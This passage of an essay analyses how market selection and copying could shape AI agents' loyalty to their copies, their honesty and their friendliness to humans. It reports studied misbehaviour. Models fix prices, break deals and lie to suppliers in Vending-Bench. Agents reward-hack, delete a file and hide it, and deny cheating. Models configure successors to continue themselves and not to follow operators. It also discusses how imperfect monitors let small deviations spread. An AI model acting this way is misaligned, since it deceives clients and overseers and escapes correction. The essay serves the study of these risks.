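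For today's agents, a common owner is probably the most important bond. An owner who collects all the earnings can pay one agent's costs out of another's income, even if neither agent is disposed to help the other. If the agents were split between two rival owners, that support would stop, though copies with a shared goal might go on helping each other.

### Do language models favour their copies?

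Kundu and colleagues also had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma after telling each how similar its partner was. Six always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent, switching fully to cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity and not at all at 100. In their written reasoning, the models mostly appealed to their own payoff and seldom to the common good. Cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players, as the theory suggests.

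An earlier experiment gave less consistent results. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) used a repeated public-goods game in which each player could contribute up to 10 points a round. In the first version, they falsely told some models that they were playing against themselves. Being told this led three of the four models to contribute less if their instructions put the common good first, and more if their instructions were selfish. When four real copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played together with the common-good instructions, knowing they were playing with copies raised contributions by up to 2.5 points.

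Both experiments told the models who their partners were. In a real market, an agent would have to work this out itself, and *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that models systematically fail to recognise their own text. Models may rely on labels instead. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9 to 25 agents chose a leader or voted members out. Groups that could see each agent's model family split into factions in all 24 experiments, while groups without labels did so in none of 12. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers had shuffled them.

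Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, traces favouritism to imitation. Across eighteen models, agents favoured their own group after watching its members favour each other. In the fifteen models that saw scripted histories, this favouritism nearly vanished when the histories showed the group treating everyone equally, and it reversed when they showed the group favouring the other side. These results suggest that favouritism depends largely on what an agent has seen, so a lineage would not necessarily carry it into a new market.

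False labels weaken selection for helping copies. Suppose the A's are rare and help anyone who claims to be an A. Since helping costs the helper 10 cents and gives the recipient 30, the A's gain from it only if more than a third of the recipients are real A's. An impostor only needs to copy the name, so a lineage would need proof of identity that is harder to fake, such as a secret key or an owner who vouches for its agents.

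### Outsiders and collusion

Selection for helping copies does not favour helping anyone else. It can even favour harming other lineages, because the places they lose become available. In a market with a fixed number of places, a lineage that holds half of them fills half of those that become available, so it gains from an attack if the victim loses more places than it does. A lineage with 1 per cent of the places gains only if the victim loses more than 99 times as many as it does. Selection would therefore do little to favour random attacks by small lineages in a large market, but it might strongly favour attacks between two large ones.

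Humans are not among the copies, so their welfare matters to selection among lineages only if it affects a lineage's income. Shulman imagines a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. That prospect would deter individuals who fear for their own lives, but a superorganism of copies could treat the loss as ordinary deletion and replace its members afterwards. Shulman also sees a benefit in copying, because rival groups could use joint teams of trusted copies to enforce treaties.

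Loyalty to copies can conflict with instructions from people. Hao and Ho asked models to configure a more capable successor. Untrained models configured it to follow the human operator in 96 per cent of answers. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in only 41 to 46 per cent of answers, and made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43 to 48 per cent.

Cooperation between copies can also harm people directly. In the story behind the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two prisoners cooperate by keeping quiet, at the expense of the police. A lineage that supplied every agent in a trade could likewise limit its own numbers to keep prices high, as a single owner would. Copies that predicted each other's restraint might do this without exchanging messages that a regulator could find. The agents would then earn well above subsistence because their clients would be paying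 higher prices.

The same problem arises if a company uses one copy of a model to check another's work. An auditor from a different lineage would have less reason to keep quiet, but it might still side with other AIs. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often twelve models gave in to a majority. The rate rose from 13.3 to 17.4 per cent when the majority consisted of AIs and the experiment contrasted them with humans. When the majority came from the model's own family, the rate rose to 16.4 per cent, but that increase was not statistically significant.

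## Honesty when profit margins are thin

An agent can often earn more on a job by deceiving its client. It can report a test that it never ran, or hide a fault in its work. Honesty therefore has a cost, in lost sales, extra effort and admitted mistakes. It also has a return, because clients who trust an agent come back and spend less on checking what it does. Honesty pays if

g < pL

where g is the gain from the lie, p is the chance that someone detects it and L is the loss that follows.

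### The same lie at two margins

Suppose two agents each have a client that pays 100 dollars for one job a week and will stay another 40 weeks on average. One agent has a margin of 20 per cent, so it keeps 20 dollars per job after running costs, and the other has a margin of 1 per cent. Each notices a fault in its work that would cost 5 dollars to repair. If an agent hides the fault, there is a one-in-ten chance that its client finds out and leaves.

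| | 20 per cent margin | 1 per cent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on this job if the agent repairs the fault | 15 dollars | −4 dollars |
| Profit on this job if it hides the fault | 20 dollars | 1 dollar |
| Future profit lost if the client finds out (L) | 800 dollars | 40 dollars |
| Expected loss (pL) | 80 dollars | 4 dollars |
| Gain from hiding the fault (g) | 5 dollars | 5 dollars |
| More profitable choice | Repair | Hide |

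The same 5 dollars matters more when the margin is thin. An agent that keeps 20 dollars a job could repair a fault every week and still make money. For the agent with the thin margin, one repair uses up the profit from the next four jobs, and repairing a fault every week would bankrupt it.

The agent with the thin margin also loses less when a client leaves, only 1 dollar of profit a week. In this example, honesty pays at any margin above 1.25 dollars a job. The advantage of a wide margin is somewhat smaller in a growing market, where late earnings, like late offspring, count for less.

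A fixed penalty is more likely to bankrupt an agent with a thin profit margin. Suppose a platform fines agents 200 dollars for a proven lie. That is ten weeks' profit for the agent with the wider margin and nearly four years' profit for the agent with the thin one. If the second agent has only 20 dollars saved, the fine bankrupts it, and it loses those savings and 40 dollars of future profit. A one-in-ten chance of losing 60 dollars is an expected loss of 6 dollars, which makes honesty slightly more profitable than lying.

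If the agent has no savings, its expected loss is 4 dollars again and hiding the fault pays. A 2,000-dollar fine would not deter it any better, since it cannot lose more than it has. Charging the fine to the agent's owner would raise the expected loss to 24 dollars. In a poor market, a heavy fine can also bankrupt an honest agent after a single false accusation.

Being trusted can widen an agent's profit margin. Suppose clients spend 8 dollars checking each job from an agent they do not trust. They would pay a trusted agent up to 8 dollars more, which could raise its profit from 1 dollar a job to 9 and its expected loss from a lie to 36. Other agents would compete for this premium, but the cost of earning trust would keep the premium from disappearing, just as the 500-dollar set-up cost kept prices above running cost. An honest agent can therefore have a reputation worth protecting even at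 subsistence.

### When clients see only the average

Clients can punish a dishonest agent only if they can tell it apart from the others. In Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), buyers of used cars know the average quality on sale but not the quality of any one car. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, and most of the return to offering a good one goes to sellers as a group.

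In Akerlof's example, cars are worth anything from 0 to 2 units to their owners, spread evenly, and 1.5 times as much to buyers. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on sale is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. At any lower price, owners of the better cars among these won't sell either, and the average car left is again worth only three quarters of the price to a buyer. No cars are sold, although buyers value every car more than its owner does. Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes the loss of the honest business it drives out, as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

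Agents could end up in the same position. Suppose a careful job costs 104 dollars to supply and is worth 120 to the client, while a careless one costs 99 and is worth 90. If clients cannot tell the two apart, careless agents earn 5 dollars more on each job and multiply faster. Copying pushes the price down towards 99 dollars, where careful agents lose money even if clients would have paid more for careful work. Once the careful agents have gone, clients are paying 99 dollars for work worth 90, so they stop buying.

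Honest agents are scarce in this market even though clients want them. Akerlof notes that a merchant who can identify and guarantee good cars could profit from the gap between what owners would accept and what buyers would pay. A platform that tested agents' work could do the same if the tests cost less than the $16 of value that a careful job creates.

### One reputation for a thousand copies

A client may know which lineage an agent belongs to without knowing which copy it is. Suppose 1,000 copies work at the 1 per cent margin, each for its own client, and each finds a 5-dollar fault. Hiding all the faults gains the lineage 5,000 dollars. If each copy has a separate reputation, only the 100 or so clients who find out will leave, which costs the lineage 4,000 dollars. Lying therefore leaves it 1,000 dollars ahead.

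If the copies share a name and all the clients leave when any of them finds a lie, the lineage still gains 5,000 dollars but is almost certain to lose 40,000. Honesty is then more profitable, even at a margin where a single agent would profit from lying. Sharing a reputation also makes a repeated lie easier to detect. If a client has a one-in-ten chance of noticing the lie each time, and ten copies tell it, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one client notices.

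A shared reputation keeps copies honest only if whoever decides what they do also bears the whole lineage's losses. A copy that keeps its own earnings gains 5 dollars from a lie and expects to lose 4, so it profits from lying even though the other 999 copies together expect to lose about 4,000 dollars. The shared name is a public good that any copy can exploit unless an owner or the lineage polices it.

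The owner can also lose its interest in honesty. If a newer model is about to replace the whole lineage, there may be few future sales left to lose, and a last round of profitable lies becomes tempting. Passing the name on to the successor would preserve some reason for honesty, since those lies could then hurt the successor's sales.

### Starting again under a new name

A shared name gives an agent more to lose by cheating only if the agent cannot easily drop the name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large group of players who meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. Everyone can see the history of each name. If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who defected in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. If players can change names freely, a player can defect and then take a new name, and the next partner cannot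 tell them from a newcomer.

Players can still cooperate if newcomers have to pay their dues. In the model, newcomers cooperate with established players, who exploit them part of the time. Changing names then means going through this treatment again. If a share α of the players leaves each round and new ones replace them, the average payoff, as a fraction of what full cooperation would bring, is about

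1 − α/(2 − α)

That is 95 per cent if a tenth of the players leave each round and 86 per cent if a quarter do. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. So a market of short-lived agents would lose more to this suspicion than a market of long-lived ones.

Newcomers to real markets face similar dues. On eBay, some sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but sent them to established buyers at once. eBay's rating system also encouraged people to protect their ratings. After one sale went wrong, the buyer received a cheque for more than the purchase price and a request not to leave a negative comment.

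In the hidden-fault example, if an agent that is caught can start again under a new name for 10 dollars, its expected loss from lying is only 1 dollar. Lying is then profitable even for the agent with a 20 per cent margin. Honesty is more profitable only if a new name costs more than 50 dollars. An agent that earns 1 dollar a week for 40 weeks could not recover that, so honest newcomers would stay away until the margin rose to 1.25 dollars. Deterring this lie would therefore add about 25 cents to the price of a 100-dollar job.

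At subsistence, an owner or lender has to pay such dues for a new agent. Friedman and Resnick find a related problem, that an entry fee high enough to deter rich players can keep poor ones out altogether. In a market for agents' work, a wealthy owner might be able to buy many disposable names while an honest, self-funding agent could not afford one.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution gives each person a single, irreplaceable pseudonym in each market. A trusted intermediary checks who is asking, and encryption keeps it from learning which pseudonym that person uses. The scheme depends on people being hard to duplicate. If every new copy of an agent counted as a new person, a lineage could get another pseudonym with each copy, so the limit would have to apply to the owner or the lineage.

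### Training agents to win an audience

Dishonesty can also increase without any agent going bankrupt. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages and 20 simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message and, in one version, also on the readers' comments. GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation or disinformation.

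| Model and task, after training that included comments | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5 per cent | 0.9 per cent | 1.3 per cent |
| Llama, sales | 55.9 per cent | 2.3 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0 per cent | 5.7 per cent | 7.2 per cent |
| Llama, elections | 54.9 per cent | 5.1 per cent | 6.4 per cent |
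| Qwen, social media | 57.5 per cent | 1.7 per cent | 4.8 per cent |
| Llama, social media | 52.4 per cent | 7.8 per cent | 5.5 per cent |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentioned it, and another raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 189 per cent, but more than 95 per cent of its posts still passed the check.

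The link between lying and winning is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won hardly any more contests. Llama's posts became both more popular and more truthful, so pleasing readers did not always require lying to them.

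This is evidence about training. The process selected messages by keeping the winners and discarding the losers, but no agent earned money, copied itself or went out of business. The experiment also left out everything that made honesty profitable in the earlier examples. The readers could not return a product or avoid a seller who had misled them, so p was effectively zero. People share some of the readers' weakness at the moment of sale. In El and Zou's test, human participants comparing pairs of product descriptions preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases.

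### Lies in a simulated business

Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, puts models in charge of a simulated vending-machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a model spends a simulated year ordering stock, setting prices, paying daily fees and negotiating with suppliers, some of them adversarial.

*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) describes a competitive round in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It broke 11 agreements, lied to suppliers about rival offers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending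 Machine Simulation*.

These lies harmed different people. Ignoring a complaint harms a customer, but breaking a price-fixing agreement harms the other sellers and gives customers a lower price. An agent that kept every promise to its rivals could therefore be worse for the public. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the lab's other business simulations.

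Some lies made money. Claude World describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 won a 40 per cent price cut by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from nobody else. A supplier who cannot see a buyer's other orders has little chance of catching that lie. In the same run, the model saved hundreds of dollars over the year by not paying refunds.

The evidence is less clear on whether honesty reduced overall earnings. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 had dropped most of its predecessors' deceptive practices and also earned less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that a memory problem lowered its earnings. At its highest setting, Opus 4.8 reasoned so much that it had to condense its records more than twice as often, and so forgot more. It earned more when it reasoned less, but still not as much as Opus 4.7.

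Vending-Bench shows how trained models react to incentives, but it did not involve selection, because nobody copied the winners or removed the losers between rounds. Poverty did not force Opus 5 to lie either, since it ended the year with thousands of dollars. The models also knew that the business was simulated, so they might behave differently with real customers.

### Cheating on tasks

Some agents deceive the people who check their work through reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that satisfies the check without doing the job properly. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often 20 models do this in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates ranging from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini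 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

The test measures differences between models that result from training. It involves no competition for income, so it doesn't show selection or the effect of thin margins. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, so even one developer's models can differ widely. If clients paid for work that merely passed a check, selection would have much variation to act on.

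Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor way to catch it. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated in cybersecurity tests. When researchers asked them about it afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute used an automated monitor to detect cheating and treats its cheating rates as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss some cases.

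Cheating can also spread by imitation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. The habit carried over to a new problem, where the cheating rate was 70 per cent among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent among those that had seen an empty record.

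Imitation of this kind doesn't require any agent to be copied or go bankrupt, and it could change a market much faster than selection. It also weakens the case for relying on penalties, because a fine may make lying unprofitable for the agent that pays it while other agents still learn the trick from seeing it. Keeping rejected work out of shared records might do more to stop the trick from spreading than a larger fine.

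Public tests could make honesty more profitable by giving all copies of a model a shared reputation. If clients avoid a model that cheats in half its runs, its developer loses sales of every copy. Renaming the model would help little as long as testers run each new release, because they measure its behaviour. The tests fail to protect clients if a model can recognise them and cheats only in paid work.

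## Friendliness to humans when humans choose which agents are copied

Friendliness to humans means a stable tendency to protect human interests, including those of people who aren't paying. An agent can help its copies and never lie to its clients but still harm people. For example, it might carry out a landlord's plan to drive tenants out, or become so hard to replace that nobody dares to switch it off. A friendly agent loses income whenever it turns down harmful work or waits for a person's approval. But people buy agents, run them and pay for their copies, so they could choose the friendly ones.

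### Hendrycks's case for selfish AIs

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will mostly prevent this. His argument has four steps:

1. AIs meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition between companies and between armies determines which AIs spread, and leaves developers little room for other preferences.
3. Selfish AIs spread faster than unselfish ones.
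4. The mechanisms that make people cooperate with each other will not make AIs cooperate with people, because humans will have little to offer them.

A company that lets AIs work with little supervision can undercut one that checks everything, so companies drop checks once they seem unnecessary. Armies are under even more pressure. Hendrycks imagines commanders who expect certain defeat if the enemy uses autonomous weapons and they do not. They might well accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own weapons. One careful developer changes little, because others will supply less careful AIs.

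Hendrycks calls an AI's behaviour "selfish" if it helps the AI spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends it. He compares an agent told never to break the law with one told only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it also benefits from crimes it can get away with. Similarly, an AI that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

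The claim that humans will have little to offer concerns reciprocity. Suppose a company pays a person 5 dollars to review each of an agent's jobs. If the review prevents mistakes that would cost 8 dollars, it is worth the money. But if the agent improves until the review prevents only 1 dollar's worth of mistakes, an agent that still waits for it costs the company 4 dollars more per job than a rival that doesn't. Relatedness does not help people either, since, as Hendrycks notes, we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs.

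People can reward an agent even if they contribute nothing to its work. A retired client, for example, still pays for the job, and an agent that no client will hire has no income. Humans would stop affecting selection only if they lost control of the money and the hardware, or could not use that control to pick friendly agents.

Little of Hendrycks's argument depends on scarcity. He expects selection to be strong if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many different kinds, or if economic or international competition is intense. Companies competing in a fast-growing market could meet all these conditions while their profit margins are still wide. He mentions scarcity only in passing, for example when he says that an animal that steals food for its young in a harsh winter will probably have more surviving offspring. Subsistence makes the outcome worse for friendly agents, because a cost that brings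 no return then reduces their number as well as their share of the population.

### The domestication reply

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs meet the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. Those conditions do not specify who or what selects, so dog breeding meets them too. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses the minimal definition to show that selection will occur, then predicts its results as if nobody were guiding it.

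Hendrycks argues that developers mostly select whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices are a form of natural selection. That may be true of developers who can't act on any other preference. But the argument doesn't establish which traits make an AI competitive, and competition favours obedience if customers want obedient AIs.

Boudry and Friederich treat natural selection as a matter of degree, using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. They compare AI development with the clearest biological cases of it on several dimensions.

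| Dimension | Clearest cases of natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Copying errors, or changes that designers choose |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Ideas also pass between rival companies |
| What selects | Conditions in the wild | Developers, buyers and regulators with some foresight |

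They give most weight to the selector. Even if variation is random, intelligent selectors can steer a population towards traits they want.

Domestication is selection in which people decide which individuals reproduce, by criteria that suit people. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI models have been fully domesticated so far. For example, people at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5, which did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. Domesticated agents can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army that selected its AIs for lethality would be domesticating them too.

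The reply does not cover AIs that reproduce without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich accept that if AIs copied themselves and competed for computing time and money, many generations of selection could produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off. Agents that keep their own earnings and pay for their own copies would be in this position. Humans could still choose which agents to hire, but not which to copy. Boudry goes further in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, where he thinks it plausible that some AIs will eventually escape human control in this way, though he expects defenders to contain them much as they contain computer viruses.

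### Foxes bred for tameness

An experiment in Siberia shows how much breeding can increase friendliness. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms, and his colleague Lyudmila Trut continued the work after his death. Researchers tested young foxes by offering them food by hand while trying to touch them. They bred only the tamest foxes, about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females. The foxes had little other contact with people, so they are unlikely to have simply learned to be friendly.

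By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups were eager for human company, whimpering for attention and licking the researchers' hands. By the twentieth, the share was 35 per cent. A separate line that the team bred for aggression remained hostile. The founding foxes came from farms where people had already bred foxes for decades, so they may have been partly domesticated before the experiment began.

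The researchers controlled every mating, agreed on what they wanted and could test for it directly. They also fed the foxes whether or not their tameness earned money. When money ran short in the late 1990s, the institute cut its population from about 700 foxes to 100. Similarly, sponsored agents' friendliness doesn't have to earn back its cost, but their numbers depend on the sponsor's budget.

### When people choose what pleases them

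People don't always select what is good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that praised users' bad ideas and encouraged their doubts and anger. The company withdrew it within days and later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Before the release, users in a trial had seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off.

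Humans remained in control of the AI in this case, and they rewarded flattery because they enjoyed it, much as Hendrycks had predicted in 2023. He argued that training on human approval rewards an AI for saying what people believe, even when they are wrong. Boudry says the pressure to make AIs helpful and obedient extends "even to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". On his account, domestication produces flattery. So even a thoroughly domesticated agent can give its owner bad advice.

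OpenAI's withdrawal of the update supports the domestication reply, because the developer noticed a bad trait and removed it. But this flattery was so crude that users soon mocked it. If users prefer the slightly more flattering of two versions in 52 of every 100 comparisons, and a company always keeps the preferred version, flattery increases a little with every release without any single release looking alarming.

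Users can also protect a model they are fond of. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Hendrycks had expected charming AIs to gain an advantage because people would resist losing them.

### Profit at other people's expense

Competition has sometimes made dangerous technology safer. Boudry and Friederich give the example of airlines, which advertise their safety records because accidents and security failures drive passengers away. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy. Boudry and Friederich claim only that competition does not have to erode safety where consumers want it, regulators require it or the law makes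 companies pay for harm.

An AI agent may harm people who never hired it, whereas a plane crash harms the airline's own customers. Suppose a company can collect debts with considerate agents that bring in 100 dollars an hour, or with ruthless ones that bring in 110 dollars by also harassing people who owe nothing. The harassment costs those people 40 dollars an hour. The company will copy the ruthless agents unless it expects to pay more than 10 dollars an hour for the harm. If victims recover their losses in one case in five, it expects to pay 8 dollars, and the ruthless agents spread. If they recover them in one case in three, it expects to pay about 13 dollars, and the considerate agents spread.

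Different buyers also want different things. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry quotes their objection that when many users and competitors can copy and modify a model at little cost, selection looks more like ecology than animal breeding. A developer may select for docility, but a platform that uses its model may then select for whatever keeps people online. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders also shaped dogs and crops. He thinks varied tastes make it less likely that all AIs become selfish. If a platform breeds addictive agents, he attributes the harm to the platform's pursuit of profit, as with cigarettes.

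Human choice favours friendliness less reliably at subsistence. A dog's owner pays for its food, so a gentle breed does not have to earn as much as a fierce one. Agents that rent computing power in the same market compete for it whatever their owners' tastes. If hardware is scarce, the owners of ruthless debt-collecting agents can bid up its price until considerate agents no longer cover their costs. The considerate agents' owners must then subsidise them or shut them down, even if most owners would have preferred considerate agents. Selfishness also harms its victims about as much whether it came from blind selection or from a company's wish for profit.

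### Machines that make machines

People might keep all the money and hardware and still fail to select friendly agents. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people own every firm and all the electricity. Machines turn electricity into consumer goods or new machines. Each firm runs one machine and chooses how much electricity to give it, so people can unplug any machine.

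The software in the machine determines how to divide the output. It uses the first h units to make copies of the machine and the rest to make consumer goods. It installs itself on every copy. Production uses up one machine per round, so a machine with h = 1 exactly replaces itself. Friendliness in this model means leaving the remaining output to people.

Suppose 1,000 units of electricity are available each round, and a machine that receives e units produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output. People are best off with 1,000 machines. If every machine instead makes as many copies as it can, their number grows until each has only enough electricity to replace itself.

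| | Best outcome for people | Machines make only machines |
|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Electricity per machine | 1 | 1/3 |
| Output per machine | 2 | 1 |
| New machines per round | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Consumer goods per round | 1,000 | None |

The carrying capacity is 3,000 machines, so selection can produce subsistence in this model. In the earlier examples, free copying produced it before any selection took place.

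Suppose a copying error produces a rogue machine with h = 1.5 in the economy of 1,000. If nobody can tell it from the others, its firm gives it the usual unit of electricity. It makes 1.5 copies and only half a unit of consumer goods. Its copies do the same, so after ten rounds there are nearly 60 of them. Ely and Szentes prove that when people cannot tell machines apart, the only stable outcome has no consumer goods.

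If buyers can see exactly what software a machine runs, prices can stop the rogue. Suppose nobody will pay anything for a machine that makes too many copies. The rogue's firm would use electricity worth one unit of consumer goods and earn only half a unit, so it would unplug the machine. But if buyers ignored what they knew and paid full price for the extra copies, the rogue would be as profitable as any other machine and would spread.

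Ely and Szentes consider it more realistic that buyers observe a machine's performance with some error. Suppose buyers measure how many copies each machine has made with an error of at most 0.1, and the larger the error, the rarer it is. An efficient machine can then appear to have made up to 1.1 copies. Buyers destroy all the copies of any machine that appears to have made more than 1.1, which is the strictest limit that never punishes an efficient machine.

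| Copies a machine makes | Chance that buyers catch it | Average number of surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.5 per cent | 1.005 |
| 1.05 | 12.5 per cent | 0.92 |
| 1.10 | 50 per cent | 0.55 |

Machines that make 5 or 10 per cent too many copies die out, but those that make 1 per cent too many spread. Ely and Szentes prove that some small deviation always spreads unless monitoring is perfect. The only stable outcome is again that machines make only machines.

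The proof does not establish how long this would take. In the example, the machines that make 1.01 copies take about 140 rounds to double in number. If the largest measurement error were 0.01 instead of 0.1, even the fastest-spreading deviation would take about 14,000 rounds. Better monitoring could therefore delay the problem considerably, even though it never removes it.

The result also depends on the largest errors being vanishingly rare. If buyers' errors were equally likely at every size up to 0.1, strict enforcement would remove even machines that make 1 per cent too many copies. People in the model also cannot change a machine's software. A developer who can retrain an AI system, or who installs a tested version on each new machine, has more ways to intervene.

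### Friendliness that people can recognise

Boudry and Friederich accept that an AI which understands how people select it might hide its selfishness. But they object that such an AI must already be selfish, and that natural selection could only have made it so over many generations, without the developers noticing and selecting against the trait. They know of no compelling reason to expect this. Ely and Szentes's model suggests that it could happen through a series of deviations that are each too small to detect.

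*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that people will inevitably judge complex AIs by their outward behaviour, which makes it hard to test for rare but catastrophic failures. It adds that the most useful AIs may be harder to control. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* replies that breeders have always relied on outward behaviour, and changed dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. However, a fox could not work out what the researchers wanted and behave differently after the test. Hendrycks compares AIs that might do so to the Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions only during official tests.

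How well people can recognise friendliness determines how much it has to earn. Suppose a friendly agent gives up c dollars a job by refusing harmful work and waiting for approval. Whoever pays for copies adds v dollars for an agent they believe to be friendly. They recognise a friendly agent with probability q, and mistake an unfriendly one for friendly with probability u. If the agents are otherwise alike, the friendly one leaves more copies if

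(q − u)v > c

For example, friendliness might cost an agent 5 dollars, while buyers pay 8 dollars extra to agents they think are friendly. If buyers recognise friendly agents nine times in ten and mistake unfriendly agents for friendly ones one time in ten, friendly agents are paid 6.40 dollars more on average, so they spread. If buyers make that mistake four times in ten, the difference is only 4 dollars, which is less than friendliness costs, and friendly agents become less common. If buyers can't tell the two apart, friendly agents become less common however much extra buyers pay.

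The extra payment can come from clients, a sponsor, or an owner who wants to avoid paying damages. The debt-collection company pays nothing extra for kindness to strangers unless the law makes harassment expensive. q − u can be negative when an agent flatters users, because they may mistake the flatterer for the friendlier agent.

Friendliness therefore persists if the people who pay for copies can recognise it and reward it by more than it costs. An agent that is only slightly unfriendly saves little, but buyers may find it almost impossible to tell from a friendly one. So friendliness can persist in competition with ruthless agents but lose out to agents that only occasionally put human interests aside.

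## How exact copying and deliberate design change selection

A slightly unfriendly agent can spread only if someone or something first creates it. Living populations always contain new variants because copying DNA introduces errors. A human child carries roughly 60 to 70 mutations that neither parent had. But a computer can copy an AI model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, without error. If a million agents are and remain exact copies of one friendly agent, selection cannot make them less friendly, however poor they are.

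Identical agents still behave differently, because they meet different clients and because a language model's output is partly random. One agent might happen to tell a profitable lie, but copies of it would be no more likely to lie than copies of the others, so its success would not make lying more common.

### What can still vary

An owner can fine-tune an agent, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The owner can then copy the fine-tuned weights along with the agent's written instructions, its memory of earlier jobs, and its tools, such as programs it can run. Some of the variation in these parts is deliberate. Boudry notes that developers already improve instructions and whole models through repeated rounds of variation and selection, with people setting the benchmarks.

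*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that change these parts themselves. One coding agent initially refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. It then worked through three rounds of software problems and wrote down the strategies that had helped. With these notes in view, it refused only 54.4 per cent, although its weights had not changed. Models that trained themselves on tasks they had generated also became less safe. Agents that built their own tools produced and reused potentially insecure ones in more than 76 per cent of cases.

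Memory is also much harder than weights to copy faithfully over time. An agent with a long history has to summarise its notes, and *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can gradually change their meaning. If each summary kept 98 per cent of what mattered, 50 successive summaries would keep about 36 per cent. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), biased memories made every model tested use its tools worse, while neutral memories had little effect. According to *Agent Drift* (2026), agents' behaviour can drift even if their weights don't change, because what they write into a shared memory influences what they do next.

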